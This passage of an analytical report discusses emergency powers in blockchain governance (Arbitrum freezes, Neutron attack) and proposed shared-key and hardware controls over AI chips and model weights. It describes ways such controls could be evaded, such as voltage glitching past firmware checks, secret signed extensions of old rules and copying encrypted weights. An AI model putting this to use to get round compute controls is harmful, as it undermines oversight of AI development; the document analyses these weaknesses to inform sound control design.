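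A fork lets dissenters keep their own version of the ledger, whereas a user who objects to a veto or a council's action can only leave. In practice, dissenters are less free to stay on their version, because its coin is worth little if most people have moved to the other ledger.

Ethereum's participants gave The DAO's investors back the money an attacker had taken, but they did not do the same for the owners of the frozen Parity wallets, whose holdings were worth more in dollars. No written rule justified treating the two groups differently.

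### Wormhole and the Oasis multisig

In February 2022 thieves took $320 million from Wormhole, a bridge between blockchains. Some of the money later went into vaults that its holder managed through Oasis, a lending application. In 2023 an affiliate of the trading firm Jump Crypto obtained an order from the High Court in England requiring Oazo Apps, the company behind Oasis, to help recover the money. Oazo used its multisig wallet and a weakness in its own contracts to move the assets without the holder's private key.

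Travers Smith understands that Oasis's designers did not intend to have this power. But once the company could move the assets, a court could order it to do so. The firm also cites *Tulip Trading*, a case about whether Bitcoin's developers owe duties to people who have lost access to their bitcoin. The Court of Appeal did not settle the question, but in Travers Smith's reading the answer depends on how much control the developers have. A project that adds an emergency power may therefore acquire a legal duty to use it.

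### Kelp DAO and the Arbitrum freeze

Kelp DAO issued a token called rsETH, which was supposed to be backed by ether. On April 18, 2026, the attacker who had compromised Kelp's single verifier used a false message to obtain 116,500 unbacked rsETH. The attacker pledged these tokens as collateral on Aave and other lending services and borrowed about $236 million in ether. The loss therefore spread to lenders who had no part in Kelp's decision to rely on one verifier.

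About 30,766 ether, worth $71 million, ended up at an Arbitrum address to which only the attacker had the key. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that the Security Council moved it late on April 20, after law enforcement had supplied information about the attacker's identity. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains the method, which took a single Ethereum transaction:

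1. The council replaced the code of the inbox, the contract on Ethereum through which messages enter Arbitrum. The new version had a function that could send a message in anyone's name.
2. The council used this function to send a transfer from the attacker's address, without the attacker's signature.
3. The ether moved to an address from which only Arbitrum's governance can release it.
4. The council restored the inbox's original code.

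Other users noticed no interruption. Most replies to the council's report were grateful, and one argued that waiting for a vote would have meant losing everything. Another pointed out that the same method works on any Arbitrum address. The members chose to move one thief's money, but the code did not limit them to that, so a third reply was too generous in praising the council for using a narrow power.

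Several readers asked for published rules on when the council may do this. The constitution's example of an emergency is a critical vulnerability in one of the DAO's own networks. In April Arbitrum was working normally and the flaw was in Kelp's setup, so the council interpreted its mandate broadly.

The council could freeze the money at once but left its release to the token holders, a process that Goverland says takes about 49 days, including a week of discussion on the forum. Meanwhile, people with unpaid judgments against North Korea claimed the ether. On May 1 Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, the forum thread about the release, served a US court's restraining notice on the DAO on their behalf. Their argument relied on the public attribution of the theft, according to The Defiant's *Court greenlights Arbitrum DAO vote to move USD71M in recovered Kelp ETH*.

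Token holders backed the release in a preliminary poll with 90.96% support, but the notice restricted the DAO from moving the ether, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). The court then allowed a vote to transfer it to Aave LLC, where the notice would still apply. Arbitrum Foundation's *[Constitutional] AIP* quotes the order as stating that voters would not be violating the notice, an assurance they needed to take part safely even though the system was supposed to be automatic.

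Even with this much attention, the proposal's code did not match its description. A reader of *[Constitutional] AIP* noticed during the vote that the code would transfer about 0.05 ether less than stated. The amount was trivial, but the reader warned that the difference could matter in a lawsuit.

The council used the method again six months later, after a theft from the exchange Binance in October 2026. It froze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's governance tokens, together worth about $31 million at the prices shown in Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). The tokens carried nearly half the 150 million votes the DAO requires for a constitutional change, so the freeze also kept the thief from voting with them.

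Binance asked the DAO to return the assets, and the vote reached quorum on December 2, but at least 18 days of waiting must follow. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the transfer also depends on legal restraints and on agreements to protect the council's members and others against claims. If a council traced stolen money to the wrong address, it could take an innocent person's savings, and Travers Smith expects that person might have a claim against those who ordered the transfer.

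### Neutron and the Cosmos Hub

The developers of the Neutron blockchain put it in maintenance mode in June 2026. On September 22 an attacker bought $20,199 of its governance tokens. Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026) reports that the attacker locked them for voting 12 minutes before an expedited vote closed. If Neutron had used a balance snapshot from the start of voting, these tokens would not have counted.

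The proposal passed and gave the attacker control of two applications, Astroport and Drop, with $9.5 million in assets. Toon (2026) reports in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* that pausing Neutron trapped about $5 million. Some of the rest had reached the Cosmos Hub, a larger blockchain linked to Neutron, so the Hub's validators stopped that network too, trapping another $2.2 million. The attacker got $1.8 million out to Ethereum.

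The Hub produced no blocks for 24 hours and 48 minutes. During the halt, its validators agreed to move the attacker's ATOM, the Hub's currency, to a multisig wallet that several validator companies control. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* puts the amount at 1.73 million ATOM, while Toon and Whale Alert put it at about 1.2 million.

The Hub had no flaw of its own, but all its users went without payments for a day because of a vote on another network. The two pauses reduced the attacker's gain, G in the profit condition for takeovers, from $9.5 million to $1.8 million. The cost of the votes, C, was only about $20,000, so the attacker still made a profit of about 89 times the price of the tokens. A vetoer on Neutron could have prevented the whole loss without stopping either network.

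Stopping the Hub takes less agreement than changing its ledger. Each block needs signatures from validators with more than two-thirds of the voting weight, so validators with one-third can halt the network by going offline. Restarting it with the attacker's money moved required validators with more than two-thirds of the voting weight to run the same new software.

### The "code is law" dispute

"Code is law" is the view that a smart contract's code is the entire agreement, so whatever the code permits is allowed. People who hold this view regard the 2016 fork as a breach of that agreement. The DAO's attacker had called functions that anyone could call, and members had chosen to put their ether under that code's control.

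People accept the inconvenience of smart contracts to avoid depending on a treasurer, but if emergency powers let nine people move any balance on Arbitrum, its users depend on those nine instead. Thieves can also target the people who hold such powers. At Drift, they gained control of the platform by deceiving two council members.

A group with emergency powers may find outside pressure harder to resist than theft. If it could not intervene, it could simply say so to a government or a desperate victim, but once it has intervened, it must explain why it won't do so again. Arbitrum's second freeze came about six months after its first. Both involved large and obvious thefts, but requests may become harder to judge as people learn whom to ask.

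Defenders of intervention can point to Yam and Parity, where bugs froze money that nobody could then free. Few people would trust their savings to programs in which any mistake is final, and most of Ethereum's participants evidently agreed in 2016. Compound's members likewise created a vetoer after their own narrow escape.

Travers Smith adds that courts are unlikely to treat code as the final authority on the parties' rights, even if the parties want them to. If so, a project without emergency powers can still be sued but has fewer ways to comply with a judgment.

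The record supports vetoers more strongly than it supports councils with unlimited powers. An attentive vetoer could have stopped the takeovers at Synthetify and Term Labs, and a thief with a vetoer's keys still can't take the treasury. The freeze after the Kelp theft helped the victims, though it recovered only about a quarter of what the attacker had taken. It also required a much greater power, which someone could misuse to empty every account on the network. Two honest uses of that power in six months are little evidence of how people will use it over decades.

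### How long to wait

A waiting period gives people time to notice a malicious proposal. *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Binance's monitoring caught a suspicious proposal targeting another project's $1.2 million treasury less than 48 hours before it could take effect. If the process had been two days shorter, the warning would have come too late. But a waiting period also delays repairs, as it did at Compound in 2021.

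A simple example shows the tradeoff. Suppose a DAO can expect one malicious proposal every ten years, which would cost it $50 million, and one serious bug every five years, which loses $1 million a day until someone repairs it. Each day there is an even chance that someone notices a pending malicious proposal, and a vetoer then cancels it. If every decision waits D days, the average yearly loss in millions of dollars is

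5 × (1/2)^D + 0.2 × D.

The first term is the expected loss from attacks, and the second is the expected loss from slow repairs. If the DAO also has a council that can repair any bug in one day, however long other decisions wait, the second term is always 0.2.

| Wait in days | Yearly loss without a council | Yearly loss with a council |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.70 million | $2.70 million |
| 2 | $1.65 million | $1.45 million |
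| 4 | $1.11 million | $0.51 million |
| 7 | $1.44 million | $0.24 million |
| 14 | $2.80 million | $0.20 million |

Without a council, the best wait is four days, and a longer one does more harm than good. A council lets the DAO make everyone else wait two weeks with almost no downside. Arbitrum follows the same logic by combining a long wait for ordinary changes with no wait for emergencies.

The table leaves out the risk created by the council itself. The council saves at most $0.91 million a year, so if thieves or dishonest members could use its powers to take the same $50 million, the DAO would gain from having a council only if the yearly chance of such a theft were below about 1.8%. In the earlier example of a wallet that needs five of nine signatures, the yearly risk of theft was far below that limit with independent keys, but 5% if one company kept five of them. A DAO whose council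 carried that 5% risk would be better off with the four-day wait and no council.

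## Proposals for shared keys over AI chips and model weights

The keys in the previous sections mostly control money. States or blocs would use treaty keys, or shares of them, to authorize certain uses of AI chips or model weights under an agreement. Parts of the necessary hardware exist, but the shared control has only been designed.

### What treaty keys could control

Treaty keys could control access to a model's weights, permission for chips to keep running, or the rules that chips enforce.

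| What the keys authorize | If the states don't sign | If a thief can sign |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypting a model's weights | The model stays locked | A thief who has the encrypted file gets a permanent copy |
| Letting chips keep running | The chips stop when their current permission runs out | The thief can run any chips that accept those keys |
| Changing the chips' rules | The old rules continue, or the chips lock if the rules expire | The thief can rewrite the rules, including the list of signers |

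To lock a model, its developer encrypts the weights. The toy RSA key from earlier (n = 33, public exponent 3, private exponent 7) can encrypt as well as sign. Anyone can encrypt the number 4 by computing 4^3 mod 33 = 31. Suppose two states hold the private exponent as shares of 3 and 4, as before. To decrypt 31, one state computes 31^3 mod 33 = 25, the other computes 31^4 mod 33 = 16, and they multiply the results to get 25 × 16 mod 33 = 4. With numbers of realistic size, neither state could do this alone. In practice, the 4 would be a short key that unlocks the weights, because encrypting the whole file with RSA would be far too slow.

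Once the states decrypt the weights for someone, that person can copy them and run the model forever. Joint decryption therefore gives lasting control only if it happens inside hardware that never releases the weights.

A chip's permission to run can expire, so states can withdraw it by not renewing it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) argues that chips should need regular approval because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

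The power to change the rules is the broadest, because new rules could also determine who may decrypt a model, which chips may run and whose signatures count in later decisions.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called flexHEG that could cover all three uses. It builds on an idea by co-author David Dalrymple. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that handles everything entering or leaving the chip. This processor could keep records, encrypt results and block forbidden work. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

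One possible rule would limit the computing power used to train a single model. Each guarantee processor would attach a signed count of operations to the results it passed on. The processors could then add up the counts across thousands of chips and reveal only that the total was below the limit.

Such a processor can check what a chip computes but not what the user intends to do with the result. If a model searches a program for security flaws, the computation is the same whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. The system also can't control chips made without it, so Petrie and colleagues expect it to govern only the most computing-intensive AI development.

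States would also have to trust the processor that counts their signatures. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each build a processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production and inspectors examined one device in every 1,000, they would have a 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, chance of examining at least one doctored device. To reach 95%, they would have to examine three in every 1,000.

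### Counting the signatures

The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, its built-in software, so changing them means installing new firmware. Consumer devices typically accept firmware that the manufacturer alone has signed. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would instead require signatures from k of n listed parties. Their sample program works as follows:

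1. The processor hashes the new firmware.
2. It goes through the submitted signatures one at a time and skips any whose signer is not on its list.
3. It skips any signer it has already counted.
4. It checks each remaining signature against the hash and that signer's public key. If the signature is valid, it counts the signer.
5. It accepts the firmware as soon as it has counted k signers. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the firmware.

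Suppose the list contains five blocs, A to E, and k is 3. Someone submits two signatures from A, then one each from F, which is not on the list, C and D. The processor counts A once, ignores F, and accepts the firmware when it reaches D.

The signed hash covers only the firmware and doesn't include a counter like a Safe wallet's, so an old version with a known flaw would still have enough valid signatures years later. To reject that version, the device needs separate rollback protection, which compares the firmware's version number with one in secure memory. Petrie and Aarne list this among the features the processor should have.

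An update can also change k or the list of signers. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different updates, such as a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting one setting within a fixed range. This works only if changing the thresholds also requires the supermajority. Otherwise, the smaller majority could lower the supermajority threshold and then replace the whole system.

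Owners might not install rules they dislike. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require each chip to regularly receive a new license that states the oldest firmware version the chip may use. If licenses last three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licenses would shorten that delay but make more work for data centers, especially those that keep their chips off the internet.

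### Unanimous approval or a vote

In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, a few major states or blocs act as approvers, and all of them must sign any change. The rules can then change only if there is real agreement about a risk, and no group of approvers can turn them against another approver. But the approver least worried about a danger decides how cautious everyone will be. Adding approvers slows negotiations and makes this problem worse, because a newcomer may be even less worried. Smaller states could act together as a single approver.

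The alternative is to require k of n votes, possibly giving some states more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie worry that a coalition could use such a vote to slow down a type of chip that mainly one state uses, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. They expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto, which would bring back the system of approvers. But states that fear a concentration of power might accept the risk of being outvoted if they didn't know which of them would be the target.

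Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs at least n − k votes for a veto, where n is the total number of votes and k is the threshold for passing a rule. The correct minimum is n − k + 1. With nine votes and a threshold of six, a state with three votes leaves the others with six, enough to pass a rule without it, so it needs four. A government that negotiated its share using the wrong formula would discover the error only when the others first outvoted it.

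### Rules that expire

Under the basic version, each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, and a chip then locks until its owner installs a newer set. The first sets might last only a month so that developers could fix bugs quickly.

If the current rules expired before the approvers agreed on new ones, every chip would lock, so a single state with a veto could demand concessions in return for its signature. An approver that had secretly found a way around the rules could do more damage by refusing to sign, which would disable everyone else's chips. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers extend the current rules.

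If one approval is enough to extend existing rules, there is a new way to cheat. Suppose three blocs agree on stricter rules. One bloc could sign them in public, secretly sign an extension of the old rules, and use that extension in a hidden data center, where the chips would have no way to detect that newer rules existed.

With three blocs, the choice is as follows:

| Approvals needed for an extension | Blocs needed to keep the old rules alive | Blocs needed to lock every chip |
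|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to four, one more than the number of blocs, so making one abuse harder makes the other easier. Even in the middle row, two blocs can threaten the third with a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie add that some people might welcome such leverage, for example to win a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest two technical remedies for secret extensions, though they leave the details to further research. First, chips could report which version they are running and be unable to return to an earlier one. But a state could claim that some of its chips had gone missing in transit, and those chips would never report. Second, each approver's private key could be kept inside a separate guarantee processor, which would number everything it signs and never sign two conflicting versions. But Petrie's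 paper on off-switches recommends backing up the signing keys, because destroying all of them would permanently disable the chips. A backup in a second device could sign a conflicting version unless the two devices shared one numbering system.

A state might also find a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules and then veto the repair, which would leave it the only state not bound by the agreement. Aarne and Petrie admit that this possibility alone could make enforced rules unacceptable to major states. They think an agreement that verified compliance without enforcing it would probably be more stable, because states could drop their own restrictions as soon as they caught another state cheating.

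### Fallback rules and rules that only loosen

When their rules expire, chips could fall back on a permanent, restrictive set of rules instead of locking. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. One version would allow any computation on a group of chips too small to be dangerous, provided the group's outside connection is too slow for anyone to use it as part of a larger group. Another would permanently allow particular tasks that authorities had once approved, such as running a certain model with its safeguards in place.

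A fallback would make being outvoted less serious, so states might accept k-of-n voting more readily. Major states would probably still refuse an arrangement that could shut them out of advanced AI research indefinitely. The fallback's permanence is also a weakness, because nobody could force owners to install a fix if its rules had a flaw. An authority might also approve a model years before anyone discovered how to misuse it.

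An agreement could instead allow the rules to be loosened but never tightened. The simplest way is never to force an update, because owners will then install a new version only if it lets them do more. Aarne and Petrie imagine that, after a serious accident, states might ban all large computations on the new chips and add exceptions as they learned which computations were safe. Because the rules could not be tightened, owners would not have to worry that a later one would make their chips report to a government.

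But the states couldn't impose a stricter rule in response to a new danger or make owners repair a flaw in the original one. Researchers also keep finding ways to train models with less computing power, so a dangerous model might eventually fit under the original limit.

Dalrymple originally proposed a more ambitious system, in which the rules would limit what future rules could contain, so that no later update could add surveillance. Petrie and colleagues consider this infeasible, at least in early versions. Someone would have to define a term like "backdoor" precisely enough for a program to check, and the program could never change, so it would have to be right from the start. They also doubt that the states in charge would agree to limit their own future choices.

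### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin (2025) suggests a much simpler scheme in *d/acc*. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if it received three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The aim would be to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical time. Buterin writes that he would support the scheme if he became convinced that legal liability for harm from AI was not enough.

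The same signatures would work for every device, so the three bodies could not authorize one without authorizing all the others. Buterin chose this design because he expects that governments ordering a shutdown by law would gradually exempt their militaries and others. He also likes that devices would have to go online every week, since the inconvenience would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumer devices.

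Petrie's off-switch could disable a stolen chip while leaving others running, which Buterin's scheme can't do. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would produce a random number and accept only a license for that number. But whoever issued the licenses could also use them to favor friends or punish a rival.

Buterin does not explain how a chip would recognize last week's signatures. They would presumably have to include a date, and the chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't turn back. Petrie's blocks don't need a clock, because each license permits a certain number of operations.

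Requiring all three signatures protects well against theft but makes it easy for one missing signature to block approval. If each key again has a 5% chance of theft and a 5% chance of being unavailable, a thief would get all three about 1 time in 8,000, but at least one signature would be missing about 1 time in 7. A missing signature would stop most of the world's AI computing, whether one of the bodies had objected or merely lost its key. Aarne and Petrie mention the opposite arrangement, in which a license from any one of several major states is enough. Chips would then stop only if none of them issued one. With three states, all three keys would be unavailable about 1 time in 8,000, but a thief would get at least one key, enough to issue a license, about 1 time in 7.

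Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

### What exists and what is only designed

Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which encrypts data in hardware and can provide evidence of what software is running. A prototype that Petrie and colleagues cite used this technology to test a model without showing the model's weights to the evaluator or the test to the developer. In 2025, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using secure hardware to develop trustworthy records of how a model was trained.

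This is the closest existing technology to a model that people can use but not copy. But in April 2025, confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, which large models need. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had suggested that its next generation would. Petrie and colleagues still listed releasing a model only to approved chips, with its safeguards guaranteed, as a research goal. The prototypes also rely on the chip maker's security rather than on approval from several governments.

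Many devices also check a manufacturer's signature on their firmware at startup. Petrie and Aarne describe how an attacker with physical access can sometimes defeat this check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment, so that an invalid signature passes. Petrie's thousands of security blocks are meant to make this impractical, because an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. He estimates that 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. This is also only a design, and it would require a new generation of chips.

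Under Petrie and Aarne's 2025 plan, flexHEG still needed a suitable enclosure, a trustworthy guarantee processor, an accurate record of each computation, and software to check that record against the rules. They put the cost at $10 million to $100 million and thought deployment might take two to four years if the parts were easy to add to existing machines. If manufacturers had to build the system into new AI chips, it would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years for those chips to replace older ones in advanced AI development.

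### Replacing a weak signature method

Most of these designs depend on signatures that nobody can forge, but the signature method may fail while the chips are still in use, as the case of HAWK suggests. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that even quantum computers should be unable to forge, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in the field, then found a much faster attack than those already known. Finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

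The model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited before. For the smallest keys, this cut the work of recovering a private key from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and no working system used HAWK. But restoring the intended security would require keys twice as large, and a chip with HAWK built into its circuits might not have room for them.

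It can also take time to confirm that a method is broken. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack was easy to confirm because anyone can run the code against a weaker version and see within hours whether it recovers keys. But Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to confirm another of the model's results, a faster attack on a reduced version of the encryption standard AES. States that had agreed to replace any broken method might spend that month arguing about whether the attack worked.

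The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are more serious because they affect cryptography already in use, and more careful programming can't remove them. The companies had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum standards over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), three days before the announcement, they and six other large technology companies backed the US government's call for a faster switch.

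*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies will not publish their methods. This secrecy is sensible while so many systems are exposed, but it would cause trouble among the parties to a treaty. The US government has known about the weaknesses for some time, and most other governments presumably still don't know the details. If the weaknesses allow signatures to be forged, the US might be able to approve a rule in another state's name. Even if it couldn't, the other states would have no way to confirm that. Petrie had already listed secret knowledge of cryptographic weaknesses among the advantages a hostile state might have.

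Petrie's main design uses ECDSA and would be hard to repair, because the public keys are built into the chip's wiring. This keeps anyone from changing them, but it also means they can't be replaced. As a hedge, he would give different blocks different signature methods, including several that should resist quantum computers, so that someone who could forge ECDSA signatures still couldn't unlock the blocks that use other methods.

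Some blocks could work without cryptography. Each block would store 10,000 secret bits that the licensing authority also knows, and each license would have to contain 50 of them, chosen at random. Petrie calculates that after five years, when an attacker might have seen half the bits, guessing a license would take about a year. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because an attacker who can keep requesting new selections can wait for one made up mostly of bits already seen.

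Petrie and Aarne recommend that flexHEG devices use quantum-resistant signatures from the start. A device could change its signature method later through an ordinary update, provided its hardware could run the new one, but the old method has to authorize the change. Anyone who could forge the old signatures could approve an update that installs their own keys, so the states have to switch before forgery becomes possible. Requiring each state to sign with two unrelated methods would be safer, because if one failed, the other would still protect the update that replaced it.

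No update can protect encrypted weights that a thief has already copied. If the encryption method fails later, the thief can unlock the old copy without any of the treaty keys.

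## What the failures suggest for treaty-controlled AI keys

Researchers have proposed something close to a multisig wallet for AI training. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) suggest that AI chips could refuse a large job until every required party has signed it. Their precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon that opens only if more than one authorized person takes part. Such a system would keep one reckless developer from putting everyone at risk, but it would also give each party with a veto enormous power. Sastry and colleagues think only extreme dangers might justify it.

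*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware. It puts shared cryptographic control of training in the lowest of four classes, "speculative". No prototype exists, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys, who should hold them, or what happens when a signer doesn't respond.

The people who unlock a nuclear weapon usually serve one government, so that precedent shows little about signers who distrust one another. Blockchain groups provide more evidence, but few if any researchers have examined which of their failures would recur under a treaty. The lessons below are inferences from the blockchain cases unless a source is cited.

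### Votes

A flash loan can't win a treaty vote, because states can't borrow each other's votes. States can preserve this protection by naming each voter in the treaty and making votes non-transferable. They should also set the threshold as a share of all votes, whether or not they are cast, because at Term Labs one person with half a token won when almost nobody else had claimed a vote.

If votes depend on money, states could buy them, as token buyers could in DAOs. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project in which a group of democratic countries would jointly develop AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Each country's votes would depend on its stake. The US would get 52%, eight other founding countries 15% between them, and countries that follow the project's rules 10%.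 Other investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages, though only countries could vote. Without a limit on each buyer's share, one rich country could buy more votes than the eight other founders have together. A limit of 5% would prevent this but might leave the project short of money.

Votes based on computing power would be worse. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. With votes in those proportions, the US could meet a two-thirds threshold alone. Other members could gain votes only by building data centers faster, so a treaty meant to limit AI would reward members for expanding their computing capacity.

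Fixed votes avoid both problems but go out of date. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the International Monetary Fund, notes that voting shares are hard to change. Even after a major reform, the fund's shares differ substantially from those that economic data would give. A treaty could provide for a review of votes every ten years and delay any changes by a year, so that nobody could gain votes just before an important decision.

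Even if a state can't sell its vote, others can still pay or threaten it, and code can't detect this. Forethought's list of ways to bring the US into the project includes threats to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, and states could use the same threats to win a vote. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (2026) describes a system that unlocks surveillance video once k members approve. The paper treats an unlock by k colluding members as a decision, not a failure of the cryptography.

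Secret voting would make it harder for a briber to check how a bribed state voted. A threshold signature offers some secrecy because it doesn't reveal who signed, but a bribed state could still prove its vote by showing the briber its part of the signature. Secrecy would also prevent citizens from holding their own government to account for its vote. Open votes are probably better for a handful of governments that have to explain themselves to one another anyway, although they would let a powerful state see which states to punish for their votes.

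### Keys

At Ronin, one company ran four of nine validators, one fewer than the threshold. Forethought's plan would create a similar risk. It would divide the encrypted model weights among the nine founding countries, any six of which could unlock them. Five of the nine (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, which is one of Forethought's reasons for choosing them. If those five also kept their shares on linked networks or in the same kind of device, one break-in could expose five of the six shares a thief would need.

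Negotiators can run the same check as a wallet's designers, but they should count voting weight instead of keys and include host countries and alliances among the things that could fail. They should also make sure that after any single failure, the remaining members would still have enough voting weight to act.

Suppliers may be the hardest to separate, because states have reasons to distrust both each other's products and products they share. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could each build a protective enclosure for the same device, one inside the other. They think their plan could still work if the cost of security rose from, say, 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip. But a device that depends on every bloc's part will stop working if any one of them breaks.

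Abecassis and colleagues advise mid-sized countries to minimize their use of computing capacity that is in non-member states or foreign-owned, because renting it makes them more vulnerable over time. The same applies to treaty keys, since a state that keeps its key in a foreign company's data center could lose access through a court order or sanctions, much as Multichain's team lost its servers when police detained one man. But to avoid this, small states would have to build and guard their own secure sites.

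### What a signer must be able to check

Bybit's signers could at least have recognized a wrong address. A government asked to unlock a model sees a hash, which identifies the file but doesn't show what the model can do.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, concludes that a treaty limiting AI capabilities most needs capability claims that third parties can verify. If every signer relied on a single evaluation authority set up by the treaty's members, an attacker who corrupted it could mislead them all, as attackers misled Bybit's signers through Safe's web page. It would be safer for teams from rival blocs to test each model separately. The signers who rely on any one team should not have enough voting weight to approve a request by themselves.

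Each additional team adds outsiders who may learn the developer's secrets. Sastry and colleagues recognize that voters need to know the relevant features of a training run, some of which may be sensitive. They recommend research into zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods of showing that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof might show that a run will stay below a limit on computing power, but not that the limit is safe.

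A training run is also harder to check than a finished model, because the signers can inspect only a plan. They could approve the run in stages and test the unfinished model before each new stage. If a 100-day run stopped four times, with two days of tests each time, thousands of expensive chips would sit idle for eight days.

A developer could also change a model after the vote by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples), much as the attacker replaced the program that Tornado Cash's members had approved. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. An approval should therefore specify the model's hash, and the hardware should check the hash before each run and block any file that doesn't match. Developers would then need a new approval for every improvement, including urgent safety repairs.

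Each request should also have a serial number and an expiry date, or an attacker could collect signatures early and save them for later use, as happened at Drift. An earlier expiry date gives more protection but leaves governments less time to consult their experts.

### Who can change the enforcement code

Nvidia's H100 chip checks the signature on its firmware using keys Nvidia builds in at manufacture. If a treaty relied on this mechanism alone, Nvidia could presumably install firmware that ignored the states' signatures, whatever the threshold. Petrie and Aarne's remedy, firmware that needs the states' own signatures, would prevent this. Changing the firmware, the list of signers or the thresholds should require at least as much voting weight as the most dangerous action the chip controls.

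The drawback is that if a flaw let owners escape the rules, it would stay unfixed while governments negotiated. To limit the damage in the meantime, a smaller group of members could have the power to restrict the affected chips but not to rewrite their rules.

A treaty's text and its cryptography can also disagree, as Compound's written quorum and its code did. Under Forethought's plan, releasing the model weights requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The US has 52% of the votes, so it can veto any release. But any six founders can unlock the weights with their key shares, even if the US isn't one of them. The designers could require the US key share for every unlocking, but then losing it would lock the model for good unless the US had a backup.

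The enforcement hardware can also have weaknesses. Ansari doubts that the small security blocks in Petrie's off-switch have enough room for defenses against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. One larger processor in a sealed enclosure, as in flexHEG, is easier to protect physically, but a flaw in it would affect everything it controls.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a different kind of automatic enforcement, in which AI agents obey a state's instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty. Such an agent might apply rules too broad to write into firmware. But whoever could retrain the agent could change how it interpreted the treaty, so the states would still need to share control over updates.

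### Where the comparison breaks down

Ethereum's participants reversed the theft from The DAO with a fork that changed the ledger, and freezes and negotiations recovered some cryptocurrency from other thefts, but none of these methods could recall copied model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that openly released models resemble encryption more than centrifuges, because anyone can distribute them instantly. Sastry and colleagues find comparisons with nuclear weapons weak for a similar reason. Knowing how a bomb works has often not been enough to build one, whereas someone with moderate skill can use a leaked model without the computing power that went into training it.

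Thefts would also be harder to notice. Ronin's loss was visible on a public ledger and still went undetected for six days. A data center has no such ledger, and a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. In *d/acc*, Buterin mentions that chips could require proof that the signatures they receive have appeared on a blockchain. This requirement could help with the secret extensions that worry Aarne and Petrie, because a bloc could not keep old rules in force without everyone being able to see the signature. Outsiders still wouldn't know what the chips were doing, and someone would have to carry the proofs to any data center that was offline.

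A government can also send soldiers to a data center. Forethought's plan puts half of the project's data centers in the US and gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in case the US takes full control. The switches would have to work before US forces could disconnect them, and the US would know about them in advance.

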